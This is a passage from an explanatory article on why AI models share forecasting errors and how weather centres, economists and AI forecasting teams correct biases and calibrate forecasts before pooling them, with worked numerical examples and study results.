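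The 0.77 does help to predict a pool's Brier score, since that score also includes the surprises. Spiro's figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than Claude, the best of the three. The models' individual scores averaged 0.175, so pooling would have gained 0.025, more than a quarter of the gap between the average model and the community. Consulting all three was therefore more useful than an effective number of 1.18 suggests.

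Spiro also writes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as those of human forecasters, whose correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro cites a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick for the human range. Their 2012 paper *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, which appears to be an earlier draft, analysed estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, along with economists' forecasts of economic indicators. None of these are probabilities scored against outcomes of 0 or 1. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, found correlations of 0.07 to 0.18 among people given the same instructions for estimating the dates of historical events, but dates are also quantities, and a well-informed person can know them exactly.

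On Metaculus questions, people's errors would contain the same surprises as the models'. If individual forecasters had no overall bias and a Brier score of 0.12, with 0.084 of that due to surprises, their errors would have a correlation of 0.70 even if they shared no avoidable error. A fair comparison with the models would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions. Another solution is to measure errors against a good forecast instead of the outcome. Keck and Tang did this for football matches, using the probabilities implied by betting odds, although any error in the odds then becomes part of everyone's measured error.

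Human ratings can cause the same problem. In the résumé study, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. If the human rater was too harsh on an applicant, both models appeared too generous, so errors in the human ratings may account for part of the correlation.

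### Possible causes of shared errors

Spiro suggests that models share errors because their training texts overlap and because developers use similar human feedback to adjust them after initial training. The evidence for the first cause is suggestive at best. Before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 over five areas. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. But the community and the models were forecasting many of the same events, so the same unexpected outcomes affect both sets of errors in this comparison too, especially in technology, where there were only 16 questions from that period.

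Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that similar post-training makes models alike, but they did not test this by varying the training. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

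Some shared "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) notes that "a wrong label is wrong for every model at once." Even a few such mistakes can produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, in which accurate models agree more on their errors. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and two models err independently, choosing at random among the wrong options. If each knows 60% of the true answers, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions both are marked wrong on, close to the chance rate of 33%. If each knows 90%, they will agree on 78%, because both answered most of those questions correctly.

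Real tests do contain wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the multiple-choice statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys, both in an exam with 25 such questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found 134 questions out of 1,500 where all the usable model answers agreed on an option other than the key. These questions are only candidates for correction, because the models could instead share an error.

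Agreement data alone can't separate the causes of shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, missed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The paper lists biases from shared training text, common misconceptions and flaws in the questions as possible reasons. A person can find the flawed questions by checking them. To separate the other causes, developers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text or post-training.

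### Models from the same family

If common training causes shared errors, models from the same family (similar models built by one developer) should share more of them. The evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and found that patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 for pairs from the same family and 0.53 for pairs from different families. Kim and colleagues found that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement on errors by 7.6 percentage points and a shared company raised it by 6.6. On HELM, a shared company made a difference of only 2.2 points, and in the résumé study the difference was not statistically significant.

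Other studies found no family effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs among their 15 models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. That comparison involved only a few models, but it fits another result from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models of similar size agreed more on their errors. A large and a small model from one family may therefore differ more in their errors than two large models from different companies.

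Even where the family effect is clear, models from different families still make correlated errors, so the developer's name is only a weak clue to whether two models share errors. With the correlations from *Hidden Clones*, two models from the same family have an effective number of 2/1.67 = 1.20, and two from different families have an effective number of 2/1.53 = 1.31.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better clue in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of their 38 models, then measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's, which it does more when the texts share more patterns. After they corrected for how often each character occurred, similarity of meaning and accuracy, models with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on all ten tests, none of which had used these prompts. The average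 rank correlation was only −0.22, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a pool more accurate. Because the method needs no known answers, it could help people choose models before any outcomes are available.

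## Bias correction and combination in weather and economic forecasting

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts within days, so they have long records of how each of their models errs. They use these records to correct each model before combining it with others, and sometimes to decide how much weight to give it. Economic forecasters use similar methods, but their figures come out monthly or quarterly, so they have far fewer past cases to learn from.

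### Why centres combine models and why biases last

Several weather centres run their own models, and a forecaster who uses only the best one may miss information that the others contain. *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination* (Siegert and Stephenson, 2019) points out that the model with the best record over a few past cases may not be the best in future, and that the ranking can change with the measure of accuracy.

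Each model repeats some errors because their causes persist from one forecast to the next. A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and only approximates processes inside a box, such as cloud formation. If the boxes are too large to represent a mountain, every forecast is made without it. *A review of multimodel superensemble forecasting for weather, seasonal climate, and hurricanes* (2016) lists other causes, including the model's estimate of the current weather and its treatment of oceans and land surfaces. Because forecasting centres handle these things differently, each model has its own pattern of systematic errors.

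AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of solving physical equations, but they also have biases. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied a correction system designed for traditional models, unchanged, to forecasts from the AI model AIFS. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improved AIFS's accuracy about as much as it improved that of the traditional models.

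Most of the error in the Fermi experiment was specific to individual questions. Weather centres, however, answer nearly the same questions every day, such as what the noon temperature will be in a given town tomorrow, so they can estimate a separate bias for each place, variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made).

### The bias-removed mean

The simpler of the two standard methods is the bias-removed ensemble mean. For each model, the forecaster averages the errors over a training period of recent days and subtracts that average from the new forecast. The combined forecast is the plain mean of these corrected forecasts.

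Suppose three models forecast tomorrow's temperature in a town:

| Model | Forecast (°C) | Past mean error (°C) | Corrected forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.8 | +3.0 | 21.8 |
| B | 24.1 | +2.0 | 22.1 |
| C | 20.5 | −1.0 | 21.5 |
| Mean | 23.1 | +1.3 | 21.8 |

If the temperature turns out to be 21.6 °C, the correction has reduced the error of the mean from 1.5 to 0.2 degrees. It has also reduced the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts from 4.3 to 0.6 degrees, so most of the models' disagreement came from their different biases.

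### The superensemble

The bias-removed mean gives a poor model as much weight as a good one. Krishnamurti, Kishtawal and colleagues (1999), in *Improved Weather and Seasonal Climate Forecasts from Multimodel Superensemble*, introduced a method that corrects the models and weights them at the same time:

S = Ō + Σ aᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄ᵢ)

Here Ō is the average observed value over the training period, Fᵢ is model i's new forecast, and F̄ᵢ is the average of its forecasts over the training period. The difference Fᵢ − F̄ᵢ is how far the new forecast is from that model's average, so any constant bias cancels out. The weights aᵢ come from a regression that minimizes the total squared error over the training period. If every weight is 1/N, where N is the number of models, the formula gives the bias-removed mean.

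Suppose the observed temperature in the example averaged 20.0 °C over the training period. The models' forecasts then averaged 23.0, 22.0 and 19.0 °C, and the new forecasts are 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 degrees above those averages. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the superensemble forecast is 20.0 + 0.90 + 0.63 + 0.15, or about 21.7 °C.

The weights need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. This lets the method compensate for models that predict too little variation in rainfall, which subtracting a bias cannot do, as a forecast for the Philippines during a typhoon in July 2002 shows. *Superensemble Forecasts for Weather and Climate*, by Krishnamurti, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, gives the figures for nine models. The plain mean was 51.7 mm in a day, the bias-removed mean 61.9 mm and the superensemble 101.7 mm, while the observed amount was 110.4 mm. The nine weights add up to 1.82, so if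 every model predicts 10 mm more rain than it usually does, the superensemble predicts 18 mm more. The case was favourable, though, since the same researchers found that the superensemble generally underestimated rain above 75 mm a day by roughly a factor of two.

Larger tests used the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard guide to large-scale weather. Forecasters often score predictions of this height by the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal, and regard 0.6 as the threshold for a useful forecast. *Improved Skill for the Anomaly Correlation of Geopotential Heights at 500 hPa* (Krishnamurti, Rajendran and colleagues, 2003) reports about a month of six-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere, in which the best model scored 0.653, the plain mean 0.700 and the superensemble 0.748. Plain averaging therefore accounted for about half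 of the superensemble's gain over the best model. For the whole globe, the superensemble scored 0.799 and the best model 0.713. When the researchers left out the two best models, the superensemble still scored 0.740.

*A Comparison of Three Kinds of Multimodel Ensemble Forecast Techniques* (Zhi, Qi and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods using forecasts from European, Japanese, American and British centres. For forecasts one to five days ahead, the superensemble's typical error in the same pressure-height measure was about 16% below the best model's, while the bias-removed mean's was about 8% below. At six and seven days, the methods were about equally good. These figures cover only the second half of August 2007. Leaving out the model with the largest errors improved the bias-removed mean but hardly changed the superensemble, which had already given that model little weight.

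### Correcting before or after averaging

With equal weights and a fixed shift for each model, it doesn't matter whether the forecaster corrects before or after averaging. If bᵢ is model i's past mean error,

mean of (Fᵢ − bᵢ) = mean of Fᵢ − mean of bᵢ.

In the example, the mean of the three biases is +1.33. Subtracting it from the raw mean of 23.13 gives 21.8 °C, the same as before. The equality holds for unequal weights too, as long as they are fixed in advance.

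With the median, correcting the forecasts before combining them gives a different result from correcting afterwards. The median of the corrected forecasts is 21.8 °C, while the median of the raw ones is model B's 24.1 °C. If B is usually in the middle, the raw median has a past bias of about +2.0 °C, and subtracting it gives 22.1 °C.

The order of correction and combination matters even more when models vote, because a forecast temperature can't be corrected once it has been reduced to a yes or no. Suppose three models vote on whether the temperature will exceed 22 °C. The raw forecasts give a two-to-one majority for yes, but the corrected forecasts give a two-to-one majority for no, the right answer.

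Correcting each model's forecast before averaging also helps when the set of available models changes. If model C's forecast is missing one day, the raw mean of A and B is 24.45 °C. Subtracting the three-model mean's bias of 1.33 °C leaves 23.1 °C, while correcting A and B separately gives about 22.0 °C.

Biases can also distort fitted weights. Suppose a forecaster fits weights to the raw forecasts of A and C and requires the weights to add up to 1. A quarter for A and three quarters for C would cancel their biases of +3.0 and −1.0 exactly, so the regression may give C more weight even if A is more accurate once corrected. The superensemble avoids this by subtracting each model's average before fitting the weights.

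Correcting forecasts both before and after combining them sometimes helps. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, studied probability forecasts of temperature at sites in the United Kingdom. They corrected the average and spread of forecasts from a traditional model and an AI model, then mixed the two in equal parts. Correcting the individual forecasts improved the mixture, and correcting the mixture as well improved it further, especially at short lead times. One reason is that mixing forecasts with different centres adds spread. If two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 1 degree but their centres are 2 degrees apart, the mixture has a standard deviation of 1.41 degrees, which may be too wide even if each forecast was well calibrated.

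### The cost of correcting

A correction can make forecasts worse because the forecaster must estimate the bias from past errors, which also contain noise. Suppose a model has a true bias b, and its errors scatter around b with standard deviation σ. Without correction, its expected squared error is b² + σ². A bias estimated from n independent past cases has a variance of σ²/n, so after correction the expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n. Correcting therefore helps only if

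|b| > σ/√n.

With σ = 1.2 degrees and n = 9, the threshold is 0.4 degrees. Correcting a bias of 0.3 would remove 0.09 from the expected squared error but add 0.16. The biases of 3.0, 2.0 and −1.0 in the example are well above the threshold in magnitude. In practice the forecaster knows only the estimated bias, and with nine cases even an unbiased model would show a mean error of more than 0.4 in either direction about a third of the time.

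Errors on successive days are rarely independent, which raises the threshold. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days and so on, 30 days are equivalent to about 10 independent cases, and the threshold is 0.38 degrees instead of 0.22.

Fitting weights takes more data than estimating biases, because the regression also requires estimating how the models' forecasts vary together. Siegert and Stephenson illustrate this with six models' seasonal forecasts of sea temperature in the Pacific, using only about thirty past years of data. When they predicted each year from the others, freely fitted weights gave a mean squared error of 0.330, against 0.281 for equal weights. Economists call the same problem the forecast combination puzzle.

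A longer training period reduces this problem, but old cases may come from a different season or an earlier version of the model. The best length is a compromise that depends on the method. Zhi and colleagues found that the bias-removed mean worked best in most areas with fewer than 30 days of training, while the superensemble needed about 45 days. This is probably because the bias-removed mean estimates only one number per model at each place, and a few weeks are enough for that.

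### Combining AI weather models

Purohit, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Skill of Medium Range Forecasts*, applied the superensemble to three AI weather models, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, using machine learning to choose weights that varied with place and time. For winter temperatures in Germany, the combined forecast for day 11 was as accurate as the best single model's forecast for day 10. They say the models' persistent biases make such a method necessary, but a comparison with the best single model does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting biases and how much from simple averaging.

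The second AI system allows a better comparison. Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues (2025), in *MoWE*, trained a small neural network to combine Pangu-Weather with two other AI models, Aurora and FCN3. At every point on the globe, the network gives each model a weight and then adds a correction:

combined forecast = Σ (weight × model's forecast) + correction.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If all three models are 2 degrees too warm, no weights can remove the error, but the added correction can. The network learned from forecasts for 1980 to 2014, and in a test on 2015 its typical error two days ahead was up to 10% below the best single model's. It also beat the plain mean of the three models on every variable tested, even though that mean outperformed each single model from about one to two days ahead.

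An AI model and a traditional one can still make similar errors. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues compared a traditional British model with two models from the European weather centre ECMWF, one traditional and one AI. Two days ahead, a blend of the British model and the AI model had an error about 12% lower than the average of the two models' errors, because their forecasts differed. For a blend of the two ECMWF models, the reduction was about 9%. The AI model had learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with its traditional model, which may explain why the two ECMWF models' errors were more alike. The blend with the British model was also better overall, but mainly because the British model was the most accurate at most lead times and usually had 80% of the weight.

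### Economic forecasts whose errors persist

A bias can also drift. If economists underestimate unemployment this quarter, they will often underestimate it next quarter too, even if their errors average zero over many years. In that case, the latest error is more useful than the long-run average. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose a simple correction:

new forecast = combined forecast + 0.5 × (last actual value − last combined forecast).

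Their first example is a classic one, two methods of forecasting monthly air travel in 1953. The better method had a mean squared error of 188. Averaging the two forecasts reduced this to 150, and the correction reduced it further, to 103. In March the average forecast was 21 units too low, so the correction added 10.5 to the April forecast, which reduced its error from 20 to 9.5. But the correction made the May forecast worse, leaving it 13 units too high instead of 3.

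Such a correction works better when successive errors are more strongly correlated. If the errors centre on zero and their correlation is r, adding half the last error to the next forecast multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × r, or 1.25 − r, so the correction helps only if r is above 0.25. In the air travel data, r was about 0.54, which implies a 29% reduction, close to the actual 31%. In a simulation where successive errors became much less correlated halfway through, the correction raised the mean squared error by 11% after the change.

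Liu and Vasnev then tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks a panel of economists for quarterly forecasts. When 2020 to 2022 were excluded, the method reduced the typical error of next-quarter forecasts by 14% for unemployment and 15% for both economic output and industrial production, but did not improve forecasts of consumer prices. When those pandemic years were included, the correction increased the unemployment error by 16%, because it carried huge errors from one quarter into the next.

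Even these gains are larger than a forecaster could have achieved at the time of the survey. When the economists forecast the next quarter, the official figure for the current quarter is not yet out, so nobody knows their latest error. When Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing figure with the panel's own estimate, the best correction reduced the error by 5% for unemployment and by almost nothing for the other three series. When they used the last fully known error instead, the gain was at most 1%.

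They correct the average forecast rather than each economist's forecasts. The two approaches would be equivalent if every economist had the same factor of 0.5 and the panel never changed. Estimating a separate factor for each economist gives different results, and each extra factor adds estimation error.

### What the methods require

All these methods need frequent and prompt verification. Even daily weather forecasts are verified with a delay. A ten-day forecast can't be corrected using errors from ten-day forecasts made within the past ten days, because the weather they predicted hasn't happened yet. Trotta and colleagues suggest this lag is one reason some bias remained at long lead times, although they corrected each lead time separately using the previous 30 days. Another reason was that they corrected the forecasts against a map of estimated conditions, which had its own biases relative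 to the weather stations they used for scoring.

The methods also require questions that recur in nearly the same form. A month of errors in forecasting one town's temperature helps predict tomorrow's error there, but a month of errors on elections, court cases and company profits may be little help in predicting the error on the next question, because the causes of error differ.

Finally, the models must stay much the same. In forecasts of Pacific typhoons, Krishnamurti and colleagues found that the superensemble's position errors were 61 km smaller than the best model's after one day and 198 km smaller after four. They add that these gains require no major changes to the models between training and forecasting, since a drastic change would invalidate the weights. Weather centres can test a new version by running it on past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened. That is harder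 with a language model, which may have learned the outcomes of past events in training.

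## Correcting AI forecasts and estimates before pooling them

Teams that forecast news events look for errors common to all of a system's probabilities and describe those errors with one or two numbers. They can't estimate a separate bias for each question the way weather centres do for each town.

### Shift and scale

A system's probabilities can all be too high, as when it leans toward "yes" like the three models in Spiro's study. They can also be too close to 50%, as when a system says 60% where it should say 70%, and 40% where it should say 30%. Hedging of this kind may leave no overall bias at all, because the errors above and below 50% cancel. The usual correction handles both faults on the log-odds scale:

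logit p′ = a + b · logit p

Here logit p is the log-odds of the original probability p, and p′ is the corrected probability. Changing a shifts every forecast up or down. Changing b alters how far forecasts lie from 50%, and values of b above 1 extremize them.

With a = 0 and b = √3 (about 1.73), a forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, which become 0.70, or 67%. Likewise, 40% becomes 33%, 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays the same. With a = −0.4 and b = 1, 60% becomes 50%, 50% becomes 40%, and 90% becomes 86%. Extremizing is the wrong correction for a system that forecasts 60% for events that happen half the time because it leans toward "yes". With b = √3, it increases the error from 10 points to 17.

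Fitting a and b to past forecasts with known outcomes is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who described it in 1999. Isotonic regression instead fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. It can correct forecasts that are accurate at 30% but too high at 80%, but it needs more data because it estimates many steps instead of two numbers.

Such corrections can improve forecasts more than averaging repeated forecasts does. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), single forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.146. Averaging three forecasts improved it to 0.143, while either Platt scaling or isotonic regression improved it to 0.129. Platt scaling never changes the order of the forecasts, so it did not make the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that the model had given a higher probability to an event that happened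 than to one that didn't stayed at 0.723.

The gain also depends on how badly calibrated a system is initially. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007.

### The AIA Forecaster

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who work for the investment firm Bridgewater, compared several corrections on a forecasting system the firm built. Ten agents, each running OpenAI's o3 model, search the news independently and give a probability. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning and runs further searches to settle disagreements. If the supervisor reports high confidence in a new forecast, that forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Finally, the system extremizes the result with b = √3, a value the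 team took from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid tuning it to the test.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the results were:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean, fixed b = √3 | 0.1076 |
| Mean, Platt scaling fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Mean, Platt scaling fitted to an older benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Mean, isotonic regression fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
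| Mean, isotonic regression fitted to an older benchmark | 0.1134 |

When fitting corrections to the same benchmark, the team fitted the correction for each question using only the other questions. Averaging ten runs instead of using one lowered the score by 0.0042. The fixed scaling, a formula with one preset number, lowered it by another 0.0064, so it helped more than the nine additional runs.

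Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to correcting the model's hedging, which they think comes from training on human feedback. In one case the model calculated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving a random week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for the unexpected. But correcting forecasts near certainty hardly affects the Brier score. Raising 97% to 99.8% improves it by less than 0.001 if the event happens. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, where the correction is also riskier. For example, it raises 70% to 81%, which improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

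The evidence for the supervisor is weaker. Before scaling, the supervisor improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. Two simpler supervisors did worse than the plain mean: one that weighed the ten forecasts without searching (0.1168) and one that had to pick the best of them (0.1191). The complete system, with supervisor and scaling, scored 0.1076, and the table gives the same score for scaling the mean. The published figures therefore show no gain from the supervisor once the forecasts are scaled. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar supervisor on another forecasting system, and in preliminary tests it did worse than the mean.

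The complete system was about as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whose median forecasts scored 0.1110. To make the comparison fair, the team applied the same correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. The best b for them was 1.72, almost exactly √3, and the system still scored better after they were scaled.

The team also blended the system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a blend with about one third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the price lacked. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, the blend scored 0.079, worse than the system alone at 0.075. When the system was not given the price,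 it scored 0.085 on those questions, so its forecasts had probably already used the price, and blending would then have counted the price twice.

All these events had already happened, so a search could have revealed their outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed them. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five suspicious results, the Brier score worsened by only 0.55%. They also tested the system on live markets, where its Brier score was 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but only 64 of those markets had closed in time to be scored.

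### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Hedging by individual systems is one reason to extremize, and averaging their forecasts is another, even when no system hedges. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different, well-calibrated probability forecasts is miscalibrated and not decisive enough.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Suppose an event has a 50% prior chance, and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts either 80% or 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the odds from the two clues multiply to 16 to 1 (4 × 4), so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average is still 80%. When they disagree, the average of 50% is correct. Over many events, each forecaster has a Brier score of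 0.160 (lower is better). Their average scores 0.131, or 0.118 if it is corrected to 94% or 6% whenever they agree.

If both forecasters saw the same clue, the right answer stays at 80%, as with the parliamentary bill, so the best b depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose N calibrated forecasters start from 50% and have normally distributed evidence of equal strength, and the errors in any two forecasters' evidence have correlation ρ. The best b for the mean of their log-odds is then the effective number of forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For ten forecasters, b = √3 is right if ρ is about 0.53.

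Ten copies of a model that find the same articles have a ρ close to 1. The best b is then also close to 1, so their agreement justifies almost no extremizing. In one question from Murphy's study, five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and their average was 57%. The lowest forecast, 28%, came from the only run that took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time, and extremizing with b = √3 would have made the forecast worse by raising the average to 62%.

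People who forecast the same event often know different things. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue that these differences are often a more important source of disagreement than random error. They model forecasters whose information partly overlaps. An extremizing factor b that works for a crowd of people may therefore be too large for several AI systems that use the same search engine. *Forecast combinations* points out that greater diversity among a pool's members can make pooled probabilities more underconfident, even as it improves pooled single-number estimates. A pool of very different systems therefore needs more extremizing than a pool of similar ones.

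The correction also has to move forecasts away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. Suppose an event of this kind happens 10% of the time and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found reason to raise the probability, and combining their evidence implies 62%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 19%. The formula can move forecasts away from the base rate with a suitable a (here 2.2, with b = 2).

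Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, describe a further effect, which arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95% and two forecasters err by 1.5 in log-odds in opposite directions, their forecasts are 81% and 99%. The plain average is 90%, because there is more room for error below 95% than above it. Averaging the log-odds gives 95%, so pooling on that scale removes this effect without extremizing. In Murphy's tests, averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities.

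Mixtures of forecasts that give a range of values, such as the blended temperature forecasts for the United Kingdom, can be underconfident too. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a mixture of three equally good forecasts had an average variance of 4.17, but the squared error of its mean averaged only 2.83.

A team can first correct each system's own shift and hedging, then pool the results, and then extremize the pooled forecast to account for any independent evidence the systems have. With plain averages, the order of these steps changes the answer. Applying b = √3 to 60% and 90% and then averaging gives 82%, while averaging first gives 87%. Applying √3 at both stages is roughly equivalent to b = 3, which turns 60% into 77%.

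The team can test whether a system hedges by scaling its single runs before any averaging. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), from the same Bridgewater laboratory and MIT, appear to have done this with GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, but applying b = √3 to single runs raised it from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is worse. GPT-5.1 therefore did not hedge enough to need so strong a correction.

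### Correction without a track record

Platt scaling requires known outcomes. Without them, one can still ask each system for its own answer and for a prediction of the others' average answer. In 2019, Palley and Soll proposed a method of this kind, called pivoting, for people whose information partly overlaps.

Suppose many systems estimate a harvest that will be 80 million tonnes. All have read the same outdated report, which gives 100, and each has also found its own recent source. The recent sources vary around an average of 80. If every system gives equal weight to the report and its own source, their estimates average 90. Each system is then asked to predict the others' estimates. It reasons that they have read the report too, and it uses its own estimate as its best guess of what their private sources say. The predictions therefore average 95, halfway between 100 and 90.

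The answers are 5 lower than the predictions because the private sources point lower than the report. The simplest form of pivoting moves the average by the same amount again, to 85. In symbols, if x is the average answer, y the average prediction and w the weight on private sources, the full correction is

x + (x − y)/w.

With w = 0.5 this gives 90 − 10 = 80, the true value. But w is usually unknown. Setting w = 1 gives a cautious estimate of 85, while a later method, *Neutral Pivoting*, is meant to correct more strongly.

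The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, applies a similar idea to questions with a few possible answers. It selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose six of ten systems answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia and predict that Canberra will get 10% of the votes. The other four answer Canberra, but predict that it will get only 20% because the mistake is common. The average prediction for Canberra is 14% and its actual share is 40%, so the rule selects Canberra even though Sydney has the majority.

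Both methods work only if some members have information that the others lack, and take this into account when predicting the others' answers. In the example of the parliamentary bill, all three systems relied on the same false article. Each would predict that the others would answer about 65%, the predictions would match the answers, and neither method would change anything. Copies of one model are likely to have the same problem.

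*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested a loose variant of the "surprisingly popular" rule. Three models gave a probability for every possible mark, and the rule chose the mark with the highest average probability. At all three universities in the study, this agreed less well with human markers than a plain average did. But the models did not predict one another's marks, which the original rule requires them to do, so the result is only weak evidence about that rule.

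Logical consistency is another check that requires no outcomes. If a system gives an event 60% and its opposite 52%, the total is 12 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from each gives 54% and 46%, and removes any lean toward "yes" that affects both wordings equally. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was inconsistent in this way. It scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, while a consistent forecaster would score the same on both. Yuan and colleagues also generated other related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. Making the smallest changes that made each group of forecasts consistent lowered the Brier score by 2.8%.

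### Corrections that use more than the final number

None of the formulas above can distinguish two questions that received the same forecast, and the corrections in the Fermi experiment had the same limit. Yuan and colleagues tried to overcome it by training a small language model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning along with its forecasts on each group of related questions. The trained model's forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% lower than the originals. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. When the model read the reasoning from ten runs of the same question instead of from related questions, the improvement was 8.9%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning and little from comparing questions. Simply averaging ten runs gave an improvement of 6.6%, which was not significantly different from 9.3%, so the method had no clear advantage in accuracy over averaging.

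Averaging a model's repeated answers may also discard useful information. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, corrected the answers of language models that stood in for people in surveys. Their method learns from real human answers to predict what people would say, given the question and all of the model's repeated answers. It reduced the error in predicting the average human answer by up to 58%.

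In a simulation in the same paper, correcting the mean of the model's eight answers worked as well as using all eight when the human answer depended only on their centre. When the human answer also depended on their spread, which is lost if the answers are averaged before correction, using all eight cut the squared error from 0.148 to about 0.077.

### Whether corrections transfer

A correction is useful only if the errors in new forecasts resemble those in the forecasts used to fit it. In the AIA experiment, Platt scaling fitted to an older benchmark kept about half of the improvement it achieved when fitted to the test benchmark. Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh, probably because its more flexible curve followed peculiarities of the older questions that did not recur.

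The fixed b = √3 did better on o3 than either transferred correction, but nobody could have known that in advance, and it then failed on GPT-5.1. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and small gains in preliminary tests of Kimi K2.5. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects to extremizing partly because it adds a number that someone has to choose. In hindsight, the best b for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, but reporting its score with that value would have overstated how well it could do on new questions.

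Corrections can also fail to transfer between subjects. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to models' confidence in their answers to mathematics problems. The corrections transferred unevenly, so one that works when moved from one set of problems to another may not work in reverse.

A modest number of new cases can partly solve this problem. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. In subjects it had not been trained on, its average calibration error was 0.271, and refitting with about 100 checked answers reduced this to 0.050. It was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in new subjects, and refitting did not fix this. As in weather forecasting, estimating even a shift adds error. With 100 resolved questions and forecasts near 50%, the standard error of the shift *a* is about 0.2, or 5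 percentage points, so a small lean toward "yes" may not be worth correcting.

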